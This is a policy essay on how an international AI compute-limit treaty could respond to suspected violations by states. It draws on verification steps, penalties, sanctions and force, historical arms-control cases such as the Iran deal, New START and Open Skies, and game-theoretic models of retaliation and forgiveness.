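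If the answer doesn't settle the matter, inspectors can begin a focused investigation. They apply their normal methods more intensively to the suspicious site or company, for instance by interviewing more staff or rerunning more of the declared work. If an operator has falsified 1% of the segments of a training run, inspectors who rerun 50 random segments have a 39% chance of hitting at least one false segment (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Rerunning 300 segments raises the chance to 95% but takes six times as much computation, which is too much to do at every site. Operators also lose time to such an investigation, so they have a reason to keep their records in order. The IAEA handles some ambiguous findings similarly, by remeasuring a nuclear site's whole inventory.

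The next step is more intrusive checks. A compliance test would normally output only a yes or no, but inspectors could make it output more if the accused state cooperated. More people could also read the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own staff and, if necessary, going as far as letting foreign inspectors read the code. Even a few kilobytes of extra output could reveal a valuable algorithm, and inspectors would remember what they had read.

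For extreme cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a precautionary pause, in which the accused state turns off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. The operator can switch the chips back on afterwards, although a pause looks harsher than an inspection of code. A company with a secret training method might well prefer shutting down for five days to letting an inspector read its files, and an agreement could let it choose.

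A pause is also cheaper than it sounds. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, five idle days at the 1,000-chip example site would cost about $240,000. If all 29 yearly alarms in the earlier example led to such a pause, the total would be about $7 million, most of it at innocent sites. The parties could afford to compensate those operators. (At a site with 100,000 chips, each pause would cost $24 million, and a company in a commercial race may lose more than chip time.)

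*How to Catch a GPU* treats switching off the power as the reliable fallback when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the supply to a whole facility from one point. Four of the eight proposals it compares include kill switches that disable chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to run. Anyone who controls such a switch could also use it to cripple a rival's economy, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve each use. A pause also has no effect on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

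### Penalties for doubtful findings

Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, which are either part of the normal penalty or the full penalty applied with some probability. They want to deter a state from committing several doubtful violations that add up to a significant one.

Suppose inspectors have five findings about the same country, each 30% likely to be real. None comes near the 75% that justified a penalty in the earlier illustration. But if the findings are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one is real (1 − 0.7⁵) and a 47% chance that at least two are.

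The 83% figure assumes that the five findings are independent. If all five came from one badly calibrated meter, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one is real would still be 30%. If there is an even chance that they share a cause like this, the chance that at least one is real is 57%. A government that counted findings without checking where they came from could make a confident accusation based on one faulty instrument. Even if the findings are independent, the 83% doesn't show which of them are real, so it can't justify a penalty aimed at a particular model.

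The average number of real violations among the five is 1.5 whether or not the findings are independent. This is a good reason to penalise each finding separately, at 30% of the full penalty, rather than wait until the findings together look damning. Suppose each small violation is worth 1 to a state and the full penalty is 4. If nobody penalises findings below 75%, a state can commit five violations and gain 5 without any penalty. A penalty of 1.2 for each finding makes this unprofitable as long as at least five violations in six produce a finding.

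Partial penalties would also fall on innocent states. If 70% of the findings are false, innocent states would bear more than twice as much of the total penalty as guilty ones. A partial penalty should therefore be reversible, such as a temporary cut in how much computation a state may use. The random version imposes the same penalty on average, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting the loss of a data centre in a lottery. Governments would accept random selection for a focused investigation much more readily.

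### Confiscation, sanctions and force

Under Article XI of the draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include force.

Surrendering the chips can be far too harsh a penalty for a small breach. The example run exceeded the limit by 2×10²³ FLOP, which is about four days' work for the site at 60% utilisation, but the site's chips are worth about $30 million. Inspectors could instead keep the chips under seal for two weeks and then return them. The operator would lose more than three times the computation it had gained. It would still have to give up the model, because otherwise it would keep an illegal model after only a temporary loss of computation.

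Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as the target. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access, which a government could scale to the severity of the breach. Dunworth notes that some commentators consider sanctions counterproductive, citing Iraq, Iran and North Korea as apparent examples.

Except in emergencies, Scher and colleagues want governments to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions under Article XII. These actions range from cyber sabotage to the seizure or bombing of chip clusters. A government that takes them must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

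The table shows how the five steps from Baker and colleagues could fit together with the draft's heavier measures.

| Step | Trigger | Main cost | Reversible? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any doubt | Staff time | Yes | Nobody, though the answer may be useless |
| Focused investigation | Poor answer | Inspectors and computation | Yes | The host, by refusing access |
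| More intrusive checks | Continuing doubt | Secrets | No | The accused state |
| Precautionary pause | Technical body cannot verify the site's work | Idle chips | Yes | Nobody on paper, the host in practice |
| Partial penalty | Repeated doubtful findings | Charges on innocent states | If the parties can repay it | United States or China |
| Surrender of hardware | Council finds a violation | The chips | Only if inspectors store them | United States or China |
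| Sanctions | Council finds a violation | Trade on both sides | Yes, often slowly | United States or China, but only a joint call |
| Force | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Lives, risk of war | No | Nobody beforehand |

Either founding member can veto even a modest penalty against itself, but Article XII lets any party use force without a prior vote. In a dispute between the United States and China, the draft would therefore provide for questions and perhaps a pause, but almost nothing between those and force, the most dangerous step.

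The trigger for force is also too loose, because it could cover small breaches. Article XII applies to activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence in violation of the training limits, among other rules. Since Article II presumes that aim whenever development breaks those limits without authorisation, a 20% overrun could technically meet the condition for an air strike. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should rule one out, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether they were met. Negotiators could fix this by specifying that the Article II presumption does not apply to Article XII.

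The draft's legal basis for force is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties. The Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run isn't an armed attack on any usual reading. A party's advance consent might strengthen the case for using force against it, but states outside the agreement haven't given that consent.

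### Legal limits on countermeasures

A government can also act outside the treaty's own procedures. Some of its options break no obligation, such as refusing visas or ending voluntary cooperation. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it requires no proof of a violation. A countermeasure breaks an obligation and is lawful only if the other state committed a breach first. If the accused state turns out to be innocent, the accuser has itself committed a violation. This makes countermeasures a poor response to an alarm that is 15% likely to be real.

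The articles of the International Law Commission set further limits. Countermeasures may not involve force, and they must be proportionate. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* defines this as "commensurate with the injury suffered", considering the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without this notice. As far as possible, it must choose measures that allow it to resume its own duties later. It must end them once the other state complies.

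For example, in 1978 France stopped a Pan Am flight from unloading in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. In response, the United States ordered a ban on some Air France flights, and a tribunal later confirmed its right to take countermeasures. Dunworth is less sure that this right extends to arms control, and the argument against it is strongest for bans on using particular weapons. Governments have also disputed the conditions for taking countermeasures. According to Chatham House, the United States called the conditions other than necessity and proportionality "far from clear".

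An AI agreement could avoid much of this uncertainty by authorising specific penalties, since a state that imposes an authorised penalty breaks no obligation. Without such a clause, a government might respond to an illegal training run with one of its own. That would be an especially bad countermeasure, because nobody could reliably undo it.

### Heavy water above the limit

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers is an example of leniency that worked. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One limit capped Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors need to run, at 130 tonnes.

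On 17 February 2016, a month after the Iran nuclear deal took effect, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water, 0.7% over the limit, according to Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016). Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad, and an American official quoted by Rudaw said it had not tried to hide anything. In April, the United States agreed to buy 32 tonnes for $8.6 million, which helped keep the stock down.

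It happened again that autumn. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, raised the growing stock with Iran on 2 November, according to a Reuters report republished by Human Rights Voices (2016). Six days later inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes, and the following day Iran wrote that it planned to send 5 tonnes abroad (IAEA (2016)). Nobody imposed a penalty, but according to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016), Amano said publicly that such situations should be avoided "in order to maintain international confidence".

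Critics thought this too soft. FDD's *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran’s Heavy Water* (2016) objected that the agency had reported the February shipment before verifying how much had left. The two sides also disagreed about what counted toward the limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* counted 135.2 tonnes, including 11 tonnes that Iran was storing abroad but still owned. By that count, shipping the water out of the country didn't end the violation.

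The quiet response still looks right. The excesses were tiny, and Iran had disabled the reactor that would have used the water. After 2016, inspectors did not find the stock above 130 tonnes again until November 2019, when Iran was openly abandoning the deal's limits. But heavy water is an easy case because a state can ship the surplus away, whereas a developer can't remove the last 0.7% of a training run from a finished model. That hardly matters when the excess is so small, but the same leniency would be riskier for an excess of 20%.

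### Restoring every sanction at once

The deal's main penalty was much larger. Under Security Council resolution 2231, a participant could complain of "significant non-performance", and all the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one government could restore the sanctions by itself and Russia and China could not stop it.

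This mechanism, known as snapback, solved the problem of vetoes but was almost useless against small breaches, because it could not restore only some of the UN sanctions. Iran had also declared in the deal that it would treat any restored sanctions, even partial ones, as grounds to stop complying. No party was therefore willing to risk the whole deal over a breach as small as 0.9 tonnes of heavy water.

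The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the deal's main limits. A year later Iran began responding in steps, about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse each one if it received the promised economic benefits.

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300 kg limit on its stock of enriched uranium, then enriches to 4.5% (limit 3.67%) |
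| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at its underground site at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Drops its remaining limits on centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60%, close to weapons grade |

Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not trigger snapback for another five and a half years. Snapback would have ended what remained of the deal, and each new step by Iran went only modestly beyond the last. The United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the country had left the deal. The Europeans triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

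By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues cite those June 2025 strikes as a precedent for Protective Actions, but the strikes are also a warning. They may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but they also led to inspectors losing access to key sites. Inspectors still had not regained it when a second war began on 28 February 2026, nor have they since, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to refer Iran to the Security Council. In November, Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

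Russia and China have also obstructed the sanctions by denying the legitimacy of the UN committee that is supposed to oversee them and effectively blocking its work, Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

No one can know whether the threat of snapback deterred larger breaches before 2018. Its later history doesn't settle the question either, because Iran was responding to an American withdrawal and not just testing what it could get away with. But the reversed vote is worth copying for small penalties. Under an AI agreement, a confirmed overrun could automatically reduce a state's computing allowance for a month unless the Council agreed by consensus to waive the penalty. The accused state could then no longer veto the penalty, and nobody would have to risk the whole agreement to punish a 20% excess.

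### Withholding data under New START

New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could inspect the other 18 times a year. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them.

On 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia non-compliant with New START for refusing inspections and failing to meet in the treaty's commission. It did not accuse Russia of having too many warheads. Three weeks later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but Russia promised to respect the warhead limit.

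The American response followed the rules on countermeasures closely. The United States withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces. From 1 June it also withheld updates on the location and status of its missiles, stopped sharing flight data from missile tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It gave Russia advance notice and offered to reverse all these measures if Russia complied. It continued to announce its ballistic missile launches, since a surprise launch could start a war.

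The measures failed to bring Russia back. Russia never resumed inspections, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its refusal was largely about Ukraine, and losing some American data mattered little by comparison. The measures did stop Russia from receiving detailed data while it provided none, which probably mattered to the US Congress.

The loss of inspections then led to more serious doubt about whether Russia was complying with the warhead limit. The United States reported that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2023, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded it by a large number. Russia's refusal caused this uncertainty, and the American response did nothing to reduce it.

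Governments in an AI agreement would face a similar temptation. If China stopped reporting its training runs, the United States could lawfully stop reporting its own, and a closely matched response is easier to defend as proportionate. However, each government would then have to guess what the other was training, and fear of a secret lead could drive both to break the limits. Suspending market access would put pressure on China without withholding information from it. Notices that prevent dangerous misunderstandings, like those of missile launches, should continue whatever happens.

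### Whether to manage violations or punish them

An old disagreement about why states break treaties underlies these choices. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They traced most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. On this view, the right response is to clarify the rule, help the violator and keep talking. They considered sanctions expensive, hard to organise and seldom effective.

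George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and punishment rare, but thought the reason was that most treaties required little more than states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise do. A deeper agreement brings larger benefits but also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger penalties.

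If cheating gains a state *G* and others prove it with probability *p*, the penalty must exceed *G*/*p* to deter it. With *p* at 0.5, the penalty must be above 2 in a shallow agreement where cheating is worth 1, and above 20 in a deep one where cheating is worth 10. Observers of the shallow agreement would see good compliance and almost no punishment, and might wrongly conclude that the deep one could work without punishment.

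Many cases fit both accounts. The United States and Russia missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stocks. The other members asked for plans and progress reports instead of imposing penalties, partly because both countries were too powerful to punish. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Chayes and Chayes would attribute the delays to limited capacity, because destroying old chemical weapons safely is slow and expensive. Downs and colleagues could answer that neither country wanted to keep the weapons, so there was little temptation to deter.

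The ozone treaty combined the two approaches. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop producing ozone-destroying chemicals on time. Other countries paid to close the factories and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. Production ended in late 2000. Nobody can say how much the money and the restrictions each contributed, but a government short of funds may need both financial help and pressure to comply quickly.

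Statistical studies of treaties face the same difficulty as research on ceasefire monitors, because states choose which treaties to join. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the apparent effect came from which countries chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries and still found an effect.

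More recent evidence favours enforcement. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and found consistent benefits only from trade and finance treaties. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective; transparency and oversight mechanisms showed no such association. This is a reason to doubt that monitoring alone would enforce an AI agreement. But most of the studies were observational, so the states' own choices may explain part of this result too.

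The draft AI agreement would be very deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would stop companies from training models that they would otherwise certainly train. Its central limit therefore needs severe penalties. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries need to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that compliance is the rational choice. Better detection also reduces the penalty required. If cheating is worth 10, the penalty must exceed 33 when the probability of detection (*p*) is 0.3, but only 11 when it is 0.9.

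Late registers and miscounted chips, by contrast, would mostly come from the causes that Chayes and Chayes describe. A ministry that can't keep its inventory up to date probably needs better software more than a fine. An honest overrun falls in between, and taking away the gain should be enough the first time.

A penalty also can't be worse for a country than leaving the agreement, or the country may leave. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and it never made up the excess. Under Article XV of the draft AI agreement, a departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during the twelve months' notice, so leaving would hurt it much more than leaving Kyoto hurt Canada. The agreement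 could therefore impose heavier penalties on most countries, but probably not on the United States or China, since nobody could easily make either of them give up the chips.

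## How punishing or tolerating small violations can end an agreement

Small violations can end an AI agreement in two ways, even though few governments would leave over one register submitted late or one oversized training run. Governments may retaliate against each other until nobody complies, or they may overlook so many violations that the limits stop restraining anyone. Reducing one risk increases the other, because forgiving more violations makes incremental cheating easier and punishing more of them makes repeated retaliation more likely.

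### How retaliation feeds on itself

If an agreement ends at the first alarm, and there is a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, it has only a 30% chance of lasting five years (0.98⁶⁰), even if nobody violates it. If it ends only when two independent systems, each with that false-alarm rate, raise an alarm in the same month, the monthly risk falls to 0.04% and the chance of lasting five years rises to about 98%.

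That figure assumes the two systems are independent. If one-tenth of the false alarms have a cause that always sets off both systems, the agreement's chance of lasting five years is 87%. As with the paired tests described earlier, requiring both alarms also lets more cheating through.

Nobody would sign a treaty that ended at the first alarm. But two governments that answer every violation with one of their own can get a similar result. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide separately, round after round, whether to comply or violate. These are one player's payoffs in each round:

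| | Rival complies | Rival violates |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Violate | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, a player scores higher by violating, whatever its rival does, so both violate and score 1. If the game is repeated, each player can make its compliance depend on the other's. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player complies in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it won computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

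Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both countries are complying when the United States wrongly concludes that China has exceeded the limit. The United States retaliates the next month. China retaliates a month later, just as the United States returns to compliance. From then on they take turns, each getting 5 one month and 0 the next, for an average of 2.5. Another mistake may end the feud, or it may leave both of them violating every month. In the long run, the four combinations in the table become equally common, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25:

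(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

Making mistakes rarer only delays this decline. If each country misreads the other in 1% of months, the expected payoff is about 2.9 after one year and 2.5 after five.

Much of the theory concerns accidental wrong moves rather than false alarms. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), for example, players sometimes make the wrong move but always know what payoff they received. A country that had violated the limit by accident could apologise. After a false alarm, the accused country has nothing to apologise for and sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Tit-for-tat works the same way in both cases, but real governments would probably find the false alarm harder to get over.

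### How much to forgive

The usual remedy is to forgive some violations at random. A player using generous tit-for-tat always complies after the rival complies, and complies with probability *q* after the rival violates. If *q* is too large, the rival will take advantage of it.

A rival that violates once and then goes back to complying gains T − R = 2 in the first month. In the second month it faces retaliation with probability 1 − *q*, which lowers its payoff by R − S = 3. The violation is unprofitable if (1 − *q*) × 3 is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

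A rival might also violate every month. It then gets T = 5 in the months when it is forgiven and P = 1 in the others. If it is forgiven with probability *q*, it averages 1 + 4*q* a month. It would get R = 3 a month by complying, so constant violation leaves it no better off as long as *q* is at most (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2.

The forgiveness rate has to satisfy both conditions:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

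At this rate, a mistake affects three months on average instead of starting endless retaliation. If each player errs in 1% of months, the average payoff is 2.97, almost as high as if neither made mistakes. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves a related result for a wider class of generous strategies, which always return to mutual cooperation when they play each other.

Forgiveness works less well when it is predictable. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player retaliates only after two violations in a row. A rival that violates every other month never provokes retaliation and averages a payoff of 4, while the forgiving player averages 1.5. Random forgiveness prevents this because the rival cannot know which violations will go unpunished.

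Governments are unlikely to settle treaty disputes by lottery, but a treaty can get much the same effect from a penalty that is always imposed and only just outweighs the gain from the violation. For example, a guaranteed penalty of 2 deters a single violation as well as a two-thirds chance of a penalty of 3.

But forgiveness doesn't make up for bad monitoring. In simulations from *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a population was much less likely to settle into cooperation when errors were more frequent.

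### Punishments that end on schedule

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem, in which the members of a cartel cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. In Green and Porter's model, a low price sets off a price war of fixed length, after which everyone goes back to limiting production. Nobody cheats, because a price war would cost them more than they would gain by cheating. Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough, and the members have to accept them because everyone would cheat without them.

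The same reasoning shows how long a punishment has to be. Suppose that false alarms occur in 2% of months and that after any alarm both countries get 1 a month until the punishment ends. A violation gains 2 immediately. If it has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, it makes a punishment 48 percentage points more likely. A three-month punishment costs each country about 5.7, and 48% of that is 2.7, which is enough to deter. Two months would not be. Weaker detection requires much longer punishments:

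| Chance that a violation raises an alarm | Shortest punishment that deters | Time in punishment if nobody cheats | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 6% | 2.89 |
| 20% | 7 months | 12% | 2.75 |
| 10% | 17 months | 25% | 2.49 |
| 5% | 100 months | 67% | 1.67 |

At 4% or less, no punishment is long enough. Innocent countries bear all the losses in the last two columns, so an agreement with weak monitoring is harmful even to countries that keep to it.

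A price war has few lasting effects, but three months of unrestricted training would produce new models that remain after the training stops. An AI agreement would therefore need a reversible punishment, such as sealing chips, instead of a temporary return to racing.

The best field evidence for starting with mild penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which examined communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals, some for centuries. In the ones that lasted, first offenders usually paid very little, and penalties rose with the seriousness and number of offences. Guards on common land in some Japanese villages could demand cash and sake from people they caught, while persistent offenders risked exclusion from village life. On one occasion, many respected farmers cut poles before the permitted date because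 they feared losing their vegetables if they waited. The guards caught them, but the farmers only had to make a donation to the village school.

Ostrom thought that most people follow a rule as long as they believe others do. The offender and everyone else learn from a small fine that somebody is watching, whereas a large fine imposed on a person in an unusual emergency causes resentment. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that they generally supported Ostrom's principles for lasting commons. But these are mostly observational studies of small communities, where villagers could often see for themselves what their neighbours were doing, and where a small violation, such as grazing one extra cow, could not give anyone permanent control of the valley.

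### Incremental cheating

Mild penalties fail if a state can accumulate violations faster than the penalties grow. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this to a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up in it, then wades a little, and each step seems to the parent too minor to quarrel over.

Whether tolerating small violations weakens an AI agreement depends on the baseline governments use to measure them. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and governments tolerate overruns of up to 20%. If they always measure from the original limit, they will respond to any run above 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. But if each tolerated run becomes the new baseline, thirteen successive overruns of 20% raise the effective limit more than tenfold (1.2¹³ = 10.7). Iran's later steps away from the nuclear deal were hard to answer for the same reason.

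The technical body could keep a running total of each state's excess FLOP and require a stronger response once the total passed, say, 5×10²³. Three overruns like the one at the example site would exceed that. Old entries should expire after a year or two, since a country with hundreds of training runs will accumulate honest mistakes. The total also needs to cover evasions that break no single rule, such as a long series of small refinements to one model.

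The usual historical warning against tolerating violations is Germany after the First World War. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union during the 1920s, then openly announced an air force and conscription in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a larger fleet than Versailles had. By then the violations were major, and better records of them wouldn't have stopped them. But each violation that went unanswered made the next one less risky for Germany.

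### Where an AI race departs from the models

In the models above, the players have similar stakes, they will play many more rounds, and no single violation can win the whole game. All three assumptions may be false in an AI race.

Suppose complying with the agreement is worth 3 units a month to a state, and the agreement has a 2% chance each month of ending for unrelated reasons. It will last 50 months on average, so complying is worth 150 units in total. If the state thinks a secret project has a 20% chance of success and values success at 1,000 units, the project is worth 200, so the threat of ending cooperation can't deter the state by itself. The threat is even weaker if both countries expect somebody to build a decisive system within a year or two, because they would have little future cooperation to lose.

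*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models these features with two countries that have paused AI development, one six months behind the other. Either can secretly resume work, but if the other finds out in time, it restarts too and the race resumes. Both pay for monitoring. The agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs each country less than that country gains from cooperating. In the main example, this condition is met until month 18.9 of the pause. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of each change matters more than the dates.

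In that example, the two countries would have equal shares of control if the race resumed. If the leader expects 55% instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts only 10.8 months. At 60%, it lasts 2.9 months.

Two equal rivals have a different problem, because a secret project puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether their agreement can hold depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes twelve months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If it takes six, the agreement can't hold at all, because the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of cooperation. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a government that thinks a short lead would be decisive will see small violations as much more threatening than one that doesn't.

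### How the Open Skies Treaty ended

The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military activity. It is a good case for studying retaliation because the violations were small and members knew whether a flight had been restricted.

One dispute began in 2014, when a Polish aircraft allegedly flew back and forth over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, for an unusually long distance (The Wilson Quarterly, 2021). Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km, citing the safety of civilian air traffic. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands.

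The other main dispute was about Georgia. The treaty kept flights at least 10 km from the border of any country that was not a member. Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states in 2008, so it applied this rule along their borders. The United States considered both regions part of Georgia, which was a member. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of using the rule to support its claim that the regions were independent, as Civil.ge's *U.S. to Withdraw from ‘Open Skies,’ Citing Russian Encroachment on Neighbors’ Sovereignty* reported. For either side, compromising on the flights would have seemed to concede its position on the regions' status.

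The treaty had a commission in Vienna that normally settled such matters, but the United States had been raising these concerns since at least 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the United States also blocked approval of Russia's new digital cameras in 2018, which delayed that year's flights. It then reversed its decision, and flights resumed in 2019.

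The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and it left six months later. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Russia began its withdrawal in January 2021, and the Biden administration decided in May not to rejoin. Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and Russia left that December.

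The disputes look more like a pretext than the cause of the American withdrawal. Other members objected to the same Russian limits but didn't think them serious enough to justify leaving, according to Riddle, a website on Russian affairs. It also suggests that the limits had little practical effect, because a 500 km flight could cover almost all of Kaliningrad and an aircraft at the right altitude could photograph well beyond a 10 km strip. The Trump administration also complained that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty to target critical infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty*. But the treaty opened each member's whole territory to observation, so photographing infrastructure did not break it. Since the administration objected to flights the treaty permitted, it would probably have been unhappy with the treaty even if Russia had lifted its limits.

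Some evidence points the other way. The Biden administration was friendlier to arms control than its predecessor, but it also blamed Russia's failure to return to compliance when it declined to rejoin the Open Skies Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. By then the disputes had given both administrations a reason to stay out.

Russia's bill to withdraw from the treaty cited the United States' continued ability to receive information gathered under it, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. American allies could still fly over Russia, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Flight limits had little to do with Russia's withdrawal.

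The American restrictions over Hawaii and the Aleutians were a tit-for-tat response to Russia's limits. They didn't make Russia lift those limits, but they didn't destroy the treaty either, and flights continued for years while each side restricted a small part of its territory. The two governments lacked a way to end the dispute. It might have helped if each restriction had lapsed after a year unless the government that imposed it publicly renewed it. Both governments would then have had regular opportunities to stop without admitting fault.

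### The case for strict enforcement

The argument for strictness is that the creation of a superintelligence may be impossible to undo, whereas a government can compensate an innocent rival for a mistaken penalty. MIRI's governance team makes this argument in a post about covert projects. The team expects that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths, including destroying the infrastructure of a country that refused adequate inspection, an attitude it calls "verification at gunpoint".

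Ordinary deterrence looks inadequate if one successful violation is enough for a catastrophe. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detecting a secret project in time is enough to deter it, because a country then expects to gain no more by cheating than by complying. But a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring and cost about four and a half times the most the two countries would be willing to pay. A government that wants to be nearly certain of detecting a secret project in time must value cooperation far more than Gan assumes, or find much cheaper monitoring.

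Strict enforcement can end an agreement by punishing countries over false alarms. If preventing a disaster is worth 1,000 times the harm of punishing an innocent country, a 0.1% chance of a real violation justifies a response. All 29 yearly alarms in the earlier example would qualify, and about 25 of them would be false. If each mistaken response had a 5% chance of ending the agreement, those 25 would leave it with a 28% chance of surviving the year (0.95²⁵). If the agreement ended, the resulting race would be hard to reverse.

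Gan also finds that a threat to restart development may not be credible early in a pause. In one version of the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. A leader that caught its rival cheating early would be better off waiting than racing, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat. It becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Threats to resume development are therefore least credible when they come from people who think AI is extremely dangerous. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem by threatening the rival's data centres instead, but that risks a war.

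Advocates of strictness can reasonably answer that they want to stop dangerous work, not to punish every irregularity. This suggests that inspectors should pause a suspicious training run within days, even on weak evidence, while governments take weeks or months to decide whether anyone deserves a penalty.

### The case for a graduated response

Supporters of a graduated response argue that early evidence is poor, so most first alarms will be false, and that many real violations will be accidents. They also argue that a mild first step keeps the accused government talking. Ostrom's studies of villages and generous tit-for-tat both support this approach for violations that are frequent and individually harmless, such as inaccurate inventories.

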